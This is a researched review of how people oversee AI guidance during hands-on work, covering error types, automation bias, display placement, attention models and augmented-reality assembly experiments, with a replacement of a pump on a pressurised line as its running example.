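# Human oversight of AI guidance in hands-on tasks, and how its presentation affects attention and error

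## How AI guides hands-on work and where a person can check it

AI guidance for hands-on work consists of the instructions and cues that an AI system gives a person during a physical task, such as assembling furniture, repairing a machine, cooking or running an experiment. The person may wear smart glasses or a headset, look at a tablet, or only listen. In the 2010s, companies already used Google Glass and similar devices to show work instructions to factory and field staff. Most earlier systems needed an expert to write the steps and place the graphics in advance (Zhao, Do and colleagues, 2025, *Guided Reality*). Language models that also take in images have removed much of that labour, because they can write a procedure on request and follow the work through a camera.

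Human oversight of such guidance means that the person can notice a wrong instruction and decline to follow it. The systems described here cannot do the physical work themselves, so an instruction changes nothing until a person carries it out. How strong a safeguard this is depends on what the person can see, how much time they have, and what they know about the job.

### The guidance loop

Suppose a technician has to replace a pump on a pressurised water line and has never worked on this model. In simplified form, she locks off the power, closes the valves on either side of the pump, drains the water trapped between them, confirms on a gauge that the pressure has gone, undoes the flange bolts, swaps the pump and puts everything back. Nearly all of this is reversible, but undoing the bolts while the line still holds pressure is not.

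A guidance system takes the technician through the job in a cycle. It stores a procedure that the plant's engineers wrote or a model generated. It estimates from the camera image which steps are complete, then uses that estimate to choose and present the next step. The technician interprets the instruction, working out which valve to turn and which way, then acts and sees a result. The camera records some of that result, and the cycle starts again.

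*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants of this kind, provides a concrete example of the cycle. At each check, the model receives the last 60 seconds of video and a log of its own earlier messages. It then stays silent, gives the next instruction, confirms that a step is complete, or issues a correction. If the technician closed a valve five minutes ago, the video no longer shows that action, and only the log can contain a record of it. The assistant's prompt in *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) adds a running record of completed, current and future subgoals, with an instruction to keep uncertainty in the record when the picture is ambiguous.

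Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, write the loop as a formula:

$$(y_t, s_{t+1}, \alpha_t) = F_\theta(o_{t-\tau:t}, s_t, q_t; B)$$

Here $o$ is what the glasses have recently sensed, $s_t$ is the system's current picture of the situation, $q_t$ is what the user wants, and $B$ is the set of limits that battery, heat and network impose. The outputs are the feedback to the wearer $y_t$, an updated picture $s_{t+1}$, and any action $\alpha_t$ that the system takes itself, such as logging a step. Because the updated picture is then used as an input, a mistake such as recording the drain valve as open when it is shut affects the next instruction and can persist until an observation or a person corrects it.

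Guided Reality shows what a fully automatic version could do in 2025, and Zhao and colleagues reported its failures in detail. The user types a question, such as how to clean a 3D printer, and points an iPad at the machine. OpenAI's GPT-4o returns a list of steps, each with its text, the part to handle and the type of visual cue to show. When the user moves to a step, Google's Gemini finds the part in a new camera image, the iPad's depth sensor locates it in space, and the app draws the cue there. The cue may be a box around a button, a moving copy of a lid, a hand in the right grip, a tool in motion or a countdown timer.

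In Zhao and colleagues' test of 15 everyday tasks, 65 of the 100 steps were fully correct. Errors in the plan caused 17 failures, and errors in making or placing the visuals caused 18. The instruction text was correct in 96 steps. If failures fell at random, a seven-step job would have only about a 5% chance of being completed without one. This illustrates how errors compound over a procedure, but the figure is too low, because the marking was strict enough to fail some cues that a user would still have understood, and newer models have since appeared.

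Sixteen people also used the system for two seven-step jobs, cleaning an office printer's scanner and resetting a 3D printer. Their error rates were 10.4% for the scanner and 7.7% for the 3D printer, compared with 17.1% and 9.8% with a plain static arrow. Completion times were about the same. All the participants worked from a plan prepared beforehand, so the comparison did not test how they would have handled a bad plan.

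### Four faults

*Wrong content* is an error in the instruction itself, such as a procedure that leaves out the draining step or gives the bolt torque for another pump. Graphics can also be wrong. When Guided Reality drew curved arrows to show a rotation, 70% were right, and the rest all had the correct axis but the wrong direction. If the technician followed such an arrow on a valve handle, she would open the valve she meant to close. She can catch wrong content by comparing it with the manufacturer's manual or the plant's isolation plan, provided the model did not also write the plan.

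In *a wrong estimate of progress*, the system has the right procedure but misjudges which step the technician has reached. For example, she rests a hand on the valve wheel, the system records the valve as closed, and it then tells her to undo the bolts. The instruction itself is correct but belongs two steps later in the job. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, found that after ordinary training on cooking recordings, a small video model confirmed 34.5% of the correctly performed steps before they had ended.

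At Meta's Connect event on 17 September 2025, the chef and influencer Jack Mancuso demonstrated Ray-Ban Meta glasses running Live AI, a mode that continuously streams what the wearer sees to the assistant. He asked what to do first for a Korean-inspired steak sauce. UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* quotes the spoken reply as "You've already combined the base ingredients", which the assistant kept repeating. TweakTown describes the bowl in front of him as empty. Mancuso handed back to Mark Zuckerberg, and Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi*, reports that both men blamed the network.

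Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, later gave a different account. Mancuso's wake phrase went out over the venue's loudspeakers and started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Metas in the building. Meta had routed all that traffic to a single development server to isolate the demonstration, and the load overwhelmed the server. TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'* adds that the rehearsal had gone smoothly, with far fewer glasses present.

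An overloaded server could easily explain a slow or missing answer, but it doesn't explain well why the AI made a fluent, specific false statement about a bowl. UploadVR noticed this gap and guessed that either the failing server returned replies stored from the rehearsal or Meta had partly staged the demonstration. Bosworth's account neither confirms nor rules out either guess. Mancuso could see the mistake without knowing its cause because the bowl was in front of him, and nothing was at stake. Someone working on a closed pipe couldn't check a statement about the pressure inside just by looking.

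One way to avoid the fault is to let the user judge when to move to the next step. In Guided Reality, the user does this by tapping an arrow. Some participants asked for the timer to advance to the next step automatically, which would be more convenient but would return that judgment to the software.

*Wrong location* means that a correct instruction points at the wrong object. Plants often install pumps in identical pairs, one running and one on standby, so a highlight on the wrong casing can send a technician to the running pump. Zhao and colleagues found that Guided Reality had trouble with small or similar-looking parts, such as middle C on a piano or the screws of a bed frame. Its virtual hand for gripping a drill sometimes landed on the background behind the handle. If the written step includes the pump's tag number, the technician can quickly catch this error by comparing it with the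 tag on the pump.

*Wrong timing* is a correct message at the wrong moment. Zhang and colleagues warn that evidence can go stale and that feedback can arrive too late to be useful. Most of Guided Reality's cues took three to four seconds to appear, and about 29 seconds when the system first had to generate a model of a missing tool. Four seconds is long enough for a technician with a wrench already on the bolt to turn it. Timing faults and progress faults often occur together, because a premature "done" also triggers the next instruction too early, but they need different remedies. A faster network would help with a late warning but would not correct a system error about the valve's state.

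### Forms of presentation

The same instruction can reach the technician in several forms.

| Form | Where the guidance appears | In the pump job |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay | On the object or place it refers to | A ring around the valve handle |
| Panel fixed to the view | In a headset window that moves with the head | "Close valve 12" stays in the corner of her view wherever she looks |
| Panel fixed to the room | In a headset window that keeps its place in the room | The same text hangs beside the pump and leaves her view when she turns away |
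| Separate screen | On a monitor, tablet or phone away from the work | The text is on a tablet on the toolbox |
| Speech | In the ear, with nothing to look at | She hears the step and has to remember it |

Overlays depend on registration, the alignment of the drawing with the real object. If the registration slips, a ring drawn around one valve handle moves to another. Text and speech avoid this failure because the technician finds the valve herself. She may still pick the wrong one, but she has to look at the labels to choose. Some products don't fit a single category. Guided Reality draws overlays on an iPad's camera picture, and Zhao and colleagues saw users shift their attention back and forth between the screen and the workspace. The position of the guidance also affects what else a person notices.

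### Automation bias

Faulty guidance does harm when the person accepts it, which is called overreliance. Psychologists study the underlying habit, relying on an automated cue instead of looking for oneself, as automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

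The habit produces two kinds of error, and one false progress estimate can cause both within a minute. In an omission error, the person misses a needed action because the guidance did not call for it, as when a technician skips draining because no draining step appears. In a commission error, the person takes a wrong action because the guidance called for it, as when the technician undoes the bolts while the gauge beside them still shows pressure.

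In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured two errors among 80 students on a simulated flight task: missing events that an automated aid failed to announce, and following the aid's wrong directives. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had the aid, which announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on six more. Skitka told the aided students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

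The aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses per 100 events against 84, so removing the aid would have lowered accuracy. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that its directives were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. The participants were students at a computer with nothing real at risk, though they used a joystick, so the task involved some manual control.

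### What a check requires

To catch a wrong instruction, the technician needs to compare the guidance, or the result of a step, with something other than the guidance itself. Asking the same assistant whether it is sure does not verify the instruction, because the second answer draws on the same video and record. She can use a pressure gauge if it sits on the section she is about to open. A gauge on the far side of a closed valve can read zero even if the pump is still under pressure.

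She also needs time before the step she cannot reverse. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report that automation bias in clinical work is more pronounced under time pressure and when an interface encourages people to accept by default. An assistant that brings up "undo the bolts" as soon as it registers the previous step as complete adds some time pressure and some encouragement to accept by default.

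Competence is harder to arrange, because people often turn to guidance when they do not know the job. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were correct, inexperienced and very experienced readers did about equally well, at 79.7% and 82.3% correct. When the suggestions were wrong, their scores fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Good guidance can therefore hide a difference in skill until the guidance fails, and even the very experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong. In a milder example, novices using Guided Reality needed help to confirm that they had picked up the right tool if it did not look exactly like the one on the screen.

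Finally, she needs the authority to refuse. If the system logs her pace and a supervisor reads the log, stopping to query a step counts against her. But authority alone is not enough. The students in Skitka's study were free to ignore the aid, yet on average they followed most of its wrong directives.

Someone who checks an AI answer at a desk already has most of these things. Both hands are free, the answer stays on the screen, a second source is a few keystrokes away, and most actions need a click that the person can withhold or reverse. Even so, people make mistakes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. The technician on the pump job has the same temptation to rely on the AI and fewer ways to catch or undo a mistake. Their gloves are wet, one hand is holding a wrench,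 and a spoken instruction doesn't stay available to reread. Once the new pump is bolted up, the flange covers the gasket, and the technician can only see whether it sits properly by taking the joint apart again.

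## Why the position of an instruction affects attention and checking

A technician replacing a pump has to turn away from the flange to read each step if the instructions are on a tablet on her toolbox. A headset that draws the step on the flange lets her keep looking at it, but also puts extra shapes in front of the part she is working on. Psychologists developed much of the theory of this trade-off for pilots, long before AI guidance existed.

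### Looking away and clutter

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Information Access Effort*, divide the space around a person's gaze into zones. Within about 3°, people can pick up information without moving their eyes. Out to roughly 20–25° they have to move their eyes, and beyond that their head and eventually their body. Effort grows with the angle, and people try to avoid it. Drivers, for example, glance at the mirror but skip the blind spot. In a simulated programming task that Warden and colleagues cite, people relied on imperfect memory when a mouse click or a glance would have given them the answer. A technician who has to turn around to see the tablet may likewise read "valve 12" once and then work from memory, at the risk of confusing it with valve 21.

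Warden and colleagues' own experiment is a reason not to overstate this effect. Twenty-six students wore a HoloLens 2, Microsoft's see-through headset, and judged numbers that appeared 2°, 16°, 32° or 50° from where they were looking. Neither speed nor accuracy declined over the whole range, but errors rose between 2° and 16°, where the students mostly moved only their eyes, and then, if anything, fell once they began turning their heads. The researchers conclude that people may avoid head movements because of the physical effort rather than the time. But at 50° the number lay outside the headset's view, so the students had to turn their heads to see it. The experiment therefore can't show how often someone doing a hands-on task would choose to look, only how quickly and accurately people respond when they do.

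The disadvantage of an overlay is clutter. In *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), students in the same headset saw a map either laid over a landscape photograph or placed beside it. They searched the landscape for camouflaged soldiers and vehicles, or answered questions about the map. With the overlay, the 49 students in the analysis made more errors searching the landscape but fewer reading the map. They also took slightly longer to answer, 7.90 seconds against 7.45.

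The researchers made sure the map never covered a target, so the extra search errors came from clutter alone. A real overlay can also hide a target, as when a bright ring around a flange covers a hairline crack in it. The researchers' preferred explanation for the lopsided result is that people prioritize whatever seems nearer to the body, as the map did because it floated about 32 cm in front of the landscape. They acknowledge that the amount of clutter, rather than its distance, might be responsible.

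The setup of this experiment favoured the separate display. The display touched the edge of the landscape, and their centres were 23.6° apart, so looking between them took a much smaller shift of gaze than looking from a flange to a toolbox. The landscape was also a flat virtual image, without the shifts in perspective that help people tell a real pipe from a graphic in front of it.

The best position for an instruction depends on what the person has to do with the information. In *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, Wickens and Carswell (1995) propose that displays used for the same task or mental operation should be close together. If the person has to combine an instruction with an object, as in "turn this handle clockwise", the instruction should be on the handle. If she needs only the object, as when she inspects a gasket for damage, the instruction should be somewhere else.

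Pooled results fit the principle fairly well. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) combined 82 effect sizes from 17 studies. Overlays made people faster at tasks that required integrating information, with no loss of accuracy, while separate displays made them more accurate when they had to focus on one source. *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays* (Fadden, Wickens and Ververs, 2000), an earlier analysis of cockpit displays, found that the head-up position helped pilots with most tasks but made them worse at detecting entirely unexpected events during the final approach.

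Checking an instruction can involve both integration and focused attention. Comparing a highlighted pump with the number on its tag is integration, and an overlay puts both in one view. Looking over the pipework for any sign that the instruction is a bad idea requires focused attention on the scene, which is where the overlay did harm. So the principle does not predict whether overlays help people check instructions in general.

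### Where the eyes go next

Wickens's SEEV model is more specific. It estimates how likely a person is to look at a given place, called an area of interest (AOI), from salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into MIDAS, a NASA simulation of human operators, using this formula:

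$$P(AOI) = s \cdot S - ef \cdot EF + ex \cdot EX + v \cdot V$$

The capital letters stand for properties of the place, and the lowercase letters are their weights. In MIDAS, salience $S$ is a property of an event and runs from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for flashing. Effort $EF$ is the angle from the current point of gaze to the place, divided by 90° and capped at 1. Expectancy $EX$ reflects how often the information there changes. To calculate value $V$, the analyst multiplies each task's importance by the place's relevance to that task and sums the results. Ratings of none, low, moderate and high become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

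Suppose the technician is looking at the flange bolts. The gauge is 36° to one side, and the tablet, if she uses one, is 72° away. Her two tasks, finishing the job and not opening a pressurised joint, are equally important. The instruction is highly relevant to the first and slightly relevant to the second, so its value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.67. The gauge is relevant only to the second, so its value is 0.5. The instruction changes fairly often, and the gauge seldom does. These inputs are invented but reasonable. With every weight set to 1 and nothing flashing, they give the following scores.

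| Where she might look next | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, as an overlay on the bolts | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Instruction, on a tablet 72° away | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Pressure gauge, 36° away | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The formula doesn't keep the sum between 0 and 1, so the results are safer to read as a ranking than as probabilities. The gauge scores the same in both arrangements. The instruction scores almost the same as the gauge with the tablet, but far higher with the overlay, because looking at it no longer takes any effort. The gap widens further when the next ring lights up. In MIDAS, that event would have a salience rating of 2, which is more than all the other values in the table combined for any one place.

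The layout of the room can change this, because effort depends on how far the gauge is from where she is currently looking. If the gauge hangs between the pump and the toolbox, it is 36° from either, and her eyes pass over it whenever she turns to the tablet. If it hangs on the far side of the pump, it is 108° from the tablet, and its score while she reads drops to −0.17. A headset could also put the ring around the gauge, which would make the check itself salient.

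The evidence for SEEV is stronger for predicting where people look than for predicting what they miss. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, report that it accounted for more than 90% of the variance in how pilots divided their looking in light-aircraft studies, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. They then used an extended version to predict how often pilots would miss unexpected events. Across six conditions, predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73, which is encouraging but, with only six points, not statistically significant by the usual test. The extended model counts an event as missed if the eyes fail to reach it within 7.5 seconds, a limit the researchers chose because it fitted earlier data. It therefore does not account for a person who looks straight at a leak and does not notice it.

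### Three ways to miss something

Attentional tunnelling means staying on one task so long that another is neglected. A technician may know about a gauge and intend to read it, but keep working through the highlighted bolts and never get to it. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, treats tunnelling as a breakdown in managing several tasks, and lists head-up displays, compelling 3D displays, dealing with faults and complacency about automation among the conditions that produce it. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2016), in *The role of time on task in multi-task management*, connect it with an extreme reluctance to switch tasks. The neglected item must need attention, but it need not be surprising or even in view.

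Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that missing an object counts as inattentional blindness only if the object is fully visible and unexpected, and the person is attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people count basketball passes in a video, and about half of them fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through. Similarly, the technician might miss water beading on a neighbouring pipe while she follows a ring around a bolt. If the ring covers the water, this is not inattentional blindness, because she could not have seen it.

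Suppose instead that her supervisor has told her to watch the gauge while she loosens the bolts, and she misses a small rise. That is a failure of divided attention, since she expected the needle might move and gave it some of her attention. Hults and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people who were counting uses of an instrument and failed to remember how many swabs remained at a surgical site. They do not count this as clear inattentional blindness, since those people probably expected swabs to be there.

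Once participants notice one unexpected object, or a researcher asks them about it, they start looking for others. Each person can therefore provide only one clean test of inattentional blindness, and a study that includes five unexpected objects in a session measures divided attention from the second one onwards.

The remedies differ too. Tests of attention and working memory predict how well people divide their attention, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles, cited by Hults and colleagues, found little evidence that they predict who notices an unexpected object. A plant that picked technicians for their concentration might get better monitoring of the gauge but no better detection of the leak. Telling the technician to look out for leaks would help by making leaks expected, but this works only for hazards that somebody has anticipated.

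### Checking as a choice

Even a technician who notices everything has to decide whether a given instruction is worth checking. Let $p$ be the chance that the step is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check catches the error, $L$ the loss if a wrong step goes through, and $c$ the cost of the check. Without a check, she loses $pL$ on average. With one, she pays $c$ and still loses $p(1-d)L$ from the errors that the check misses. Checking is the better choice when

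$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose a wrong step causes 10 minutes of rework, and a check takes 30 seconds and catches 90% of errors. If 3 in 16 steps are wrong, each check saves an average of 0.1875 × 0.9 × 10, or about 1.7 minutes, more than three times as long as the check takes. If 1 in 200 steps is wrong, each check saves less than three seconds on average. At that error rate, checking would save time overall only if a wrong step caused more than 0.5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.9), or about 111 minutes, of rework.

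If a wrong step loses 10 minutes, checking breaks even when about one step in 18 is wrong. The written instructions in Guided Reality were wrong in 4 steps out of 100, which is below that rate. So a person who stops checking a fairly good assistant may be right not to check most steps, and isn't necessarily being lazy.

Undoing the flange bolts on a pressurised line, however, can release a burst of water that injures her and floods the room, which almost anyone would consider much worse than losing 111 minutes. By this rule, she should confirm the pressure before that step even if the assistant is wrong only once in 200 steps, and leave many of the reversible steps unchecked.

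She has to estimate $p$, though, mainly from how the assistant has done so far. If the error rate is 1 in 200, there is about a 61% chance that her first 100 steps will contain no error. If she concludes that $p$ is zero, the product is zero however large $L$ is. SEEV adds its terms instead of multiplying them, so it predicts that she will still glance sometimes at a gauge she never expects to move, because of its value.

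The rule also leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly stops her on 1 in 20 correct steps, and each stop wastes two minutes, the break-even loss at an error rate of 1 in 200 rises from 111 minutes to about 133.

The position of the instruction can affect every term except the loss. An overlay may lower $c$, since her eyes are already on the work, but its clutter may also lower $d$. It may lower her estimate of $p$ too, if a ring that sits neatly on a valve makes her think the system must have identified the valve correctly. A text instruction forces her to read the valve's tag to find it. With an overlay, reading the tag is a separate step that takes extra effort, and she has to choose to do it.

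### Two predictions

An overlay could plausibly increase or reduce checking. It might free attention for checking, because the worker no longer spends effort on turning, searching and remembering, and the tags and gauges near the work stay in view. Or it might make instructions so easy to follow that the worker stops checking. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) raise this second concern in the title of *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, a study of headset cues that were occasionally wrong.

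Recent evidence on where the freed attention goes offers little support for the first prediction. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, had 30 people walk between stations in a cluttered room while a four-legged robot scouted ahead. Some wore see-through glasses that showed the route and the robot's path on the floor, and the others saw equivalent information on a phone map. The researchers occasionally paused the task to ask what participants knew about the robot and the room, including a remote-control car, an overhead obstacle and a passer-by.

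The people with glasses understood basic facts about the robot better, but they were no better at understanding or predicting its behaviour, and no more aware of their surroundings. Eye tracking showed that they looked less at the map, but they looked more at the graphics instead of the room. The study had 30 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. The glasses also showed a small map in one corner, so the study did not test overlays alone. It also measured awareness, which does not show whether a person would check a detail such as a valve's number.

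A direct test would give two groups the same instructions, with the same few errors planted in them. One group would see the instructions as an overlay and the other would see them on a separate screen. Janaka, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure*, propose a suitable measure, the false-reliance rate, which is the share of trials in which a person acts on a stale or incorrect overlay without independently verifying it. The same measure would work for instructions on a tablet.

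If the overlay group read the tags and gauges at least as often and acted on fewer of the wrong instructions, that would favour the first prediction. If they were faster when the instructions were correct but checked less and followed more of the wrong ones, that would favour the second. If they checked just as often but still missed more errors, the problem would be the quality of their checks, perhaps because of clutter.

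Speed on correct steps can't show which prediction is right, because both allow the overlay to be faster. Janaka and colleagues complain that studies of see-through headsets rarely measure how the digital and physical tasks interfere with each other. They give the example of a messaging system for smart glasses that made messaging 40% faster while accuracy on the physical task fell from 99.1% to 96.6%, a drop that a study of messaging alone would have missed.

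*Effort in Human Factors Performance and Decision Making* (Wickens, 2014) reviews research on looking, finding information and behaving safely, and treats these as expected-value decisions that may be implicit. A technician could respond to rough impressions of risk and effort without doing any arithmetic, which partly answers the objection that nobody multiplies probabilities during hands-on work.

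Skitka's flight-task students are a harder case. They guessed that nearly one directive in five was wrong, so looking at a gauge was worthwhile whenever a mistake would be more than about five or six times as bad as the effort of looking. They still followed most of the wrong directives. It would be odd if they had carefully weighed this up and decided not to look because, with no real aircraft involved, a mistake would do them almost no harm.

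The two accounts differ on how the technician will respond if someone tells her the error rate. If her checking follows something like the rule, she should check more if told that 3 steps in 16 are wrong, and less if told that it is 1 in 200. If her checking is mostly habit, the figure will make little difference, and her checking will depend instead on whether she keeps reading the tags once she no longer needs them to find the valve.

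## Experiments on speed and error when the guidance is correct

When every instruction is correct, the best a technician can do is follow it. Experiments that use only correct guidance therefore measure how quickly and accurately people carry out a step, and how hard the work feels. Many of these experiments are called augmented reality (AR) studies. AR is a broad term for adding computer graphics to a person's view of the real world. It covers both overlays and headset panels, so two "AR" studies may have tested quite different displays.

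### Block assembly

In *Comparative effectiveness of augmented reality in object assembly* (2003), Tang, Owen and colleagues reported that overlays cut errors in an assembly task by 82%. More than 500 publications have cited the paper. Tang's 2001 master's thesis, which has the same title, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Seventy-five students each built a Duplo model in 56 steps. At each step they had to find a brick of the right colour and size in an unsorted bin and put it in the right place. The instructions were pictures without words. One group had a printed manual, another had a laptop, and a third saw the pictures on a panel in a see-through headset. The fourth group saw each brick as a 3D graphic in the spot where it belonged. All four groups wore the headset, so its weight and narrow view could not explain differences between them. Afterwards the students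 rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about effort, time pressure, frustration and similar burdens.

| Guidance | Time (seconds) | Errors | Errors that followed from an earlier one | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed manual | 864 | 9.37 | 7.21 | 13.25 |
| Laptop | 686 | 8.44 | 6.17 | 12.23 |
| Headset panel | 668 | 9.50 | 7.11 | 11.04 |
| Overlay | 651 | 1.63 | 0.21 | 10.00 |

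The overlay was faster than the paper manual, and this was the only statistically significant difference in speed. The laptop and the panel saved most of the time that the overlay did, and the overlay was only 17 seconds faster than the panel. The panel was no more accurate than the paper manual. Moving the picture in front of people's eyes reduced errors only when the picture also marked the right place on the model.

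About 90% of the accuracy gap between the manual and the overlay came from errors that followed from earlier ones. A person working from a picture tends to place each brick relative to those already there, so one misplaced brick leads to several more. The overlay marked each position independently of what the person had built. First-time errors fell only from 2.16 to 1.42, which could be chance. The 82% figure therefore mostly reflects fewer errors spreading, and there is little reason to expect the same gain in a job such as replacing a pump, where a bolt's position doesn't depend on where the technician put the last one.

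Some of the panel's weakness came from the hardware. The picture appeared to be four feet away, while the bench was about a foot and a half from the eyes, so the picture seemed to be under the table. Some students looked up at a blank wall to read it. Others complained that they couldn't count the bumps on the base plate by touching the picture, as people did with the manual.

Tang also noticed that overlay users were much less likely to go back and correct an earlier mistake, and attributed this to attentional tunnelling. The thesis gives no figures for this. Another, less worrying explanation is that a misplaced brick no longer disrupted the next step, so people had less reason to notice it.

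### The Lego car

More than twenty years later, Pietschmann, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Performance and Human Factors through Visual Guidance*, found the opposite effect on accuracy. Twenty-nine people assembled a Lego car in 63 steps at three workstations, as fast as they could. All wore a HoloLens 2, which showed instructions modelled on Lego's official manual on a virtual screen above the work. Nine had only this screen. Ten also had an overlay with arrows pointing to the next workstation and part, and a hologram showing where the part should go. The other ten had the same overlay, but it switched off whenever a hand came within 10 cm so that it would not block the view while the person placed the part.

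The overlay that switched off saved 240 seconds, or 31%, compared with the screen alone, while the overlay that stayed on saved only 2%. But both overlay groups made more mistakes than the screen group. The screen group averaged 0.5 mistakes, and the group whose overlay switched off averaged 2.4.

Pietschmann and colleagues consider several causes. One is that the holograms covered the work. This fits the time results well, but it can't be the main cause of the mistakes, which stayed high even when the overlay didn't block the view. Another is that the holograms were misaligned, by an estimated half a centimetre or so, and small Lego parts can still click together when slightly out of place. The researchers doubt that this explains much, because the mistakes followed no pattern. If it does, though, some of the guidance was in effect wrong, and the experiment partly tested faulty overlays.

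Pietschmann and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the overlay made the task so easy to follow that people stopped thinking about it. Someone using the screen had to interpret a picture and compare it with the model. The overlay users gradually stopped looking back at the screen, and some put parts in the wrong place without checking. This explanation is plausible and resembles the concern that a compelling overlay discourages checking. But the experiment did not test it directly, and workload scores were about the same in all groups, which is slight evidence against the idea that the overlay reduced mental effort.

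The conflict with Tang's experiment mostly disappears when the errors are converted to rates. Overlay users made errors on 2.9% of the steps in Tang's experiment and, with the overlay that switched off, on 3.8% of the steps in the Lego car. The comparison groups differed much more, with errors on about 17% of steps for Tang's manual users and 0.8% for the Lego screen users. The two studies may have counted errors slightly differently, but the overlays seem to have performed similarly while the alternatives did not. An overlay could therefore reduce errors substantially compared with Tang's manual, but hardly at all compared with the Lego screen.

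### What happens with practice

Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso (2025), in *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays*, tested whether people need less from instructions the second time they do a job. Apprentices at a training centre in Zaragoza, Spain, repaired stone damage in car windshields by following step-by-step text. Eleven read it on a small display in Recon Jet smart glasses, and 12 read it on a smartphone. The glasses showed the text in a panel and didn't overlay anything on the windshield. Four weeks later, the apprentices did the repair again with the same device. An expert scored each repair out of 25.

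| | Time, first repair | Time, second repair | Quality, first repair | Quality, second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses | 49.4 min | 34.9 min | 19.2 | 16.6 |
| Smartphone | 47.9 min | 40.1 min | 15.9 | 19.3 |

At first, the glasses group did better work than the phone group at the same speed. By the second repair they were faster, but their work was no longer better. On average they did worse than the phone group, although a difference of that size could easily be chance with so few people.

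Gürerk and colleagues suggest that beginners have to read everything, whatever the device. On the second attempt the apprentices needed only reminders, such as how long to polish the resin, and checking the glasses was easier than reaching for a phone. The glasses users' lower quality may have resulted from working faster. In the second round, each additional minute they took was associated with about 0.64 more points. At that rate, they would have scored about 20 if they had taken as long as the phone users, who scored 19.3. This estimate comes from 11 people and is statistically weak, and slower workers may also have been more careful in other ways. The expert who scored the repairs had handed out the glasses and so knew who had used them.

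Khalil, Jubran and colleagues (2025) looked at practice within a single job in *Comparing AR Interaction Techniques and User Interfaces for Worker Guidance Systems*. Thirty-six people wearing a HoloLens 2 built a toy truck in 32 steps, guided by text, a rotating preview of each part and an animation of the assembly. The panels were anchored for half of them and floated for the other half. Within each half, people moved between steps by voice, gesture or virtual buttons.

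Neither the type of panel nor the controls made a clear difference to total time or usability ratings. People with anchored panels did learn faster. Khalil and colleagues think anchored panels suit habits people have from ordinary screens, but accidental gestures, a particular problem with the floating panels, may have contributed. It's uncertain how useful the faster learning is in practice, since it didn't clearly save time over the whole job. The study did not report errors or workload, so it can't show whether anchored panels helped people build the truck correctly.

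### Speech with pictures

Spoken guidance doesn't block the view, so it should help people who need their eyes for the task. Most of the evidence on it concerns how different kinds of speech work with different kinds of picture. In *Demystifying Human Reliance on AI through a Dual-Coding Perspective*, Hong, Choi and Boh (2025) ran two laboratory experiments in which people wearing AR devices worked through a diagnosis with an AI. A dominant tone of voice made them more efficient when it was paired with schematic pictures, and more effective when it was paired with structural ones.

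In a companion paper, *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration with AR* (2025), the same researchers varied the logic of the spoken instructions. Inductive instructions, which move from particulars to a general point, improved efficiency with schematic pictures but reduced it with structural ones. Deductive instructions, which move from a general point to particulars, made people more effective when the pictures were structural. So adding a picture to speech can help or hinder, depending on whether the picture suits the logic of the instructions.

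These experiments compare mixtures, so they do not show whether a technician would do better hearing "close valve 12" or reading it. They also concern diagnosis, where a person has to follow an argument, and the results may not carry over to jobs that mostly involve finding the right part and turning it.

### Why the results differ

*Understanding the potential of Augmented Reality in manufacturing processes* (Kaufmann, 2021), a master's thesis, pooled experiments that compared AR with conventional instructions. On average, AR had a small beneficial effect on time, a medium one on errors, and a small to medium one on mental workload. The industrial experts Kaufmann surveyed named time savings as the greatest potential of AR, although the measured effect on time was the smallest of the three. Results varied between studies by more than chance would produce, so the averages are a poor guide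 to any particular job.

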